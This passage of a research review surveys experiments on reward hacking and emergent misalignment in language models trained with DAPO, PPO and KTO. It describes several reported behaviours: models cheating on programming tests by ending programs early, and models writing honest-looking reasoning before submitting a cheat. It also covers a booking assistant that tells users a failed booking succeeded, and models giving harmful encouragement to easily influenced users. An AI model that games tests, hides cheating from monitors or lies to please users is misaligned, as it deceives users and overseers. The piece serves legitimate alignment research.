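In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom attempted an open version at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with TRL-based code and LoRA adapters. A program checked the answers, so the runs without a KL penalty needed no model other than the policy.

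They trained two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were hard programming problems whose tests a model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests could fail. In one setting, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model had learned about them earlier from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention them.

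With the tricks in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat at most settings of the KL penalty. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models needed more exploration to learn this, which Golechha and colleagues encouraged by sampling larger groups of responses and raising the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens could gain probability faster.

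The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. The table shows the Olmo models that learned about the tricks from documents, with two runs for each size. Each column gives the rate of misaligned answers on one evaluation.

| Model | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
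| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

Most of the effect comes from Frame Colleague, with a smaller part from Monitor Disruption. The published averages equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, probably because two evaluations the team dropped still count as zeros. Dividing by four raises the averages to 19%, 15%, 9% and 9%, but the misbehavior still comes mostly from Frame Colleague.

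The misalignment may also have causes other than cheating. Golechha and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled, and the 7-billion-parameter model still became slightly more misaligned. The synthetic documents increased misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

The experiment therefore reproduces reward hacking, at least when the model has enough information about the tricks, but only partly reproduces its spread to other misaligned behavior. The lack of a critic is one of many possible reasons for the difference. The base models, the training data and the judge of misalignment also differed from Anthropic's, and Golechha and colleagues did not know the details of Anthropic's algorithm. Their suggestions concern the models and tasks. For example, three tricks are easy to memorize,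 and a larger variety might force a model to learn a more general tendency to cheat.

A later experiment makes that last explanation less likely to be sufficient. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and the larger Kimi K2.5 on diverse programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in new environments with a different structure, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

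Golechha and colleagues also found that Olmo models trained with the KL penalty more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat. Models trained without the penalty more often mentioned the cheat in their reasoning. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one pair of runs at each of two model sizes. If the effect holds, a run without a reference model, and therefore without the penalty, could make reward hacking look easier to detect from the model's reasoning than it is when the penalty is on. With LoRA, the penalty takes almost no extra memory, so a small group can test both settings.

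### A PPO result that depended on the setup

An experiment repeated with a method that uses less memory can fail to find an effect because the original result was fragile. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) used PPO and reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice.

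*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) describes problems that Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found in the paper's code when they set out to build on it. The code cut each story to a small part of its length, and in an evaluation with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all. The policy could therefore do little better than guess, and the reward model could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

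Fluri and colleagues reproduced the original result with roughly the original setup, as the reward rose during PPO while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason step by step.

| Setup | Reward during PPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately the original | rose | fell slightly |
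| New model and other changes, shortened stories | rose | stayed near chance |
| New model and other changes, full stories | rose | rose from 49% to 72% |

In the middle row, accuracy no longer fell after the model and the prompting changed, even though the stories were still cut short. Missing text explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy originally declined.

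Fluri and colleagues reran only one of the original paper's settings and did not repeat its study with human judges, so their re-examination doesn't rule out that PPO can teach a model to mislead people. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's information was limited on purpose, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Fluri and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

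PPO was the algorithm in all three rows, but the conclusion still changed. A group that had repeated the study with DPO on full stories and found no misleading behavior might have attributed the difference to DPO. It makes sense to check what text the policy and the reward model actually received before attributing such a difference to the training method, because researchers are strongly tempted to shorten the text when memory is scarce. Each corrected PPO run took about eight A100 GPUs for three days (about 576 GPU-hours).

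### Manipulation learned with KTO

A method that uses less memory than PPO can also produce a failure that people usually associate with reinforcement learning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the current model talked with users simulated by language models, and KTO then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. The method needs no critic, and it can generate text and train at different times.

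The starting model had gone through safety training and almost always behaved well in three of the four kinds of conversation. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to please users. When a booking tool failed, for example, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error gave bad feedback. In conversations about personal problems, it encouraged destructive plans when the user wanted approval. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

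In one experiment, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were easy to influence. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model, and they showed none in this experiment.

Williams and colleagues expect other training methods to produce the same result, because the cause is feedback that users can be led to give. A preliminary test with expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best responses, gave similar results. They did not run PPO, so there are no reinforcement learning results to compare with theirs on how far the manipulation spreads or how well tests detect it. They cite the human study in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as support for their simulations,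 but that paper's problems make it weaker support than it seemed in 2024. The ICLR Blogposts article does accept the narrower point that training on user feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products.

Some of these findings depend on fresh samples. When another language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter caught less of this subtler behavior. Filtering a fixed dataset once would also have removed the lies, but the model could not have tried alternatives until one passed the filter.

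### Discovering an exploit and having one

Testing whether a policy will find an exploit without being shown it requires online sampling, because the policy has to discover the exploit through search. A rare exploit can spread quickly once training rewards it. If a model lies about a failed booking in 0.1% of conversations, and each round of training on new conversations triples the odds of lying, the rate passes 2% after three rounds and reaches 69% after seven. Later rounds also contain more varied lies, so training can select the most effective ones.

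Finding exploits doesn't require PPO. Policies trained with DAPO or repeated rounds of KTO found them without a critic. Studying how a policy adapts also takes fresh samples, for example to see which exploit it finds first or what it does when a developer closes one loophole. Researchers can answer these questions with a fixed dataset only if it already contains the alternatives.

Online sampling doesn't guarantee that the policy will discover the behavior, however, and reinforcement learning experiments often give it help. Marks and colleagues found that SFT before reinforcement learning was not strictly necessary, but it made the model more likely to try the biases. Golechha and colleagues supplied the tricks through prompts or documents, and the GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from documents alone. A repeated experiment may therefore fail because it gives the policy less information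 than the original did.

Other experiments start with a model that already shows the behavior and test whether an auditor can uncover it, whether an internal feature tracks it, or whether later safety training removes it. To create such a model, a researcher can ask a model to show the behavior, collect the responses and train on them without the request, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with DPO. This method doesn't test whether the behavior would have arisen by itself. The evidence from AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests building several versions of the model with different methods and matching how often they show the behavior before comparing tools.

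None of those collections includes a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the most relevant comparison is still missing. Golechha and colleagues have released checkpoints of models that learned to cheat through DAPO. A researcher could pair one model's cheating solutions with honest solutions to the same problems, then train the same starting model on those pairs with DPO until it cheats equally often. Running the same interpretability tools and misalignment tests on both models would show how much the training method matters. For Olmo 7B with a rank-64 adapter, the DPO run would need about 17 GB for its model states.
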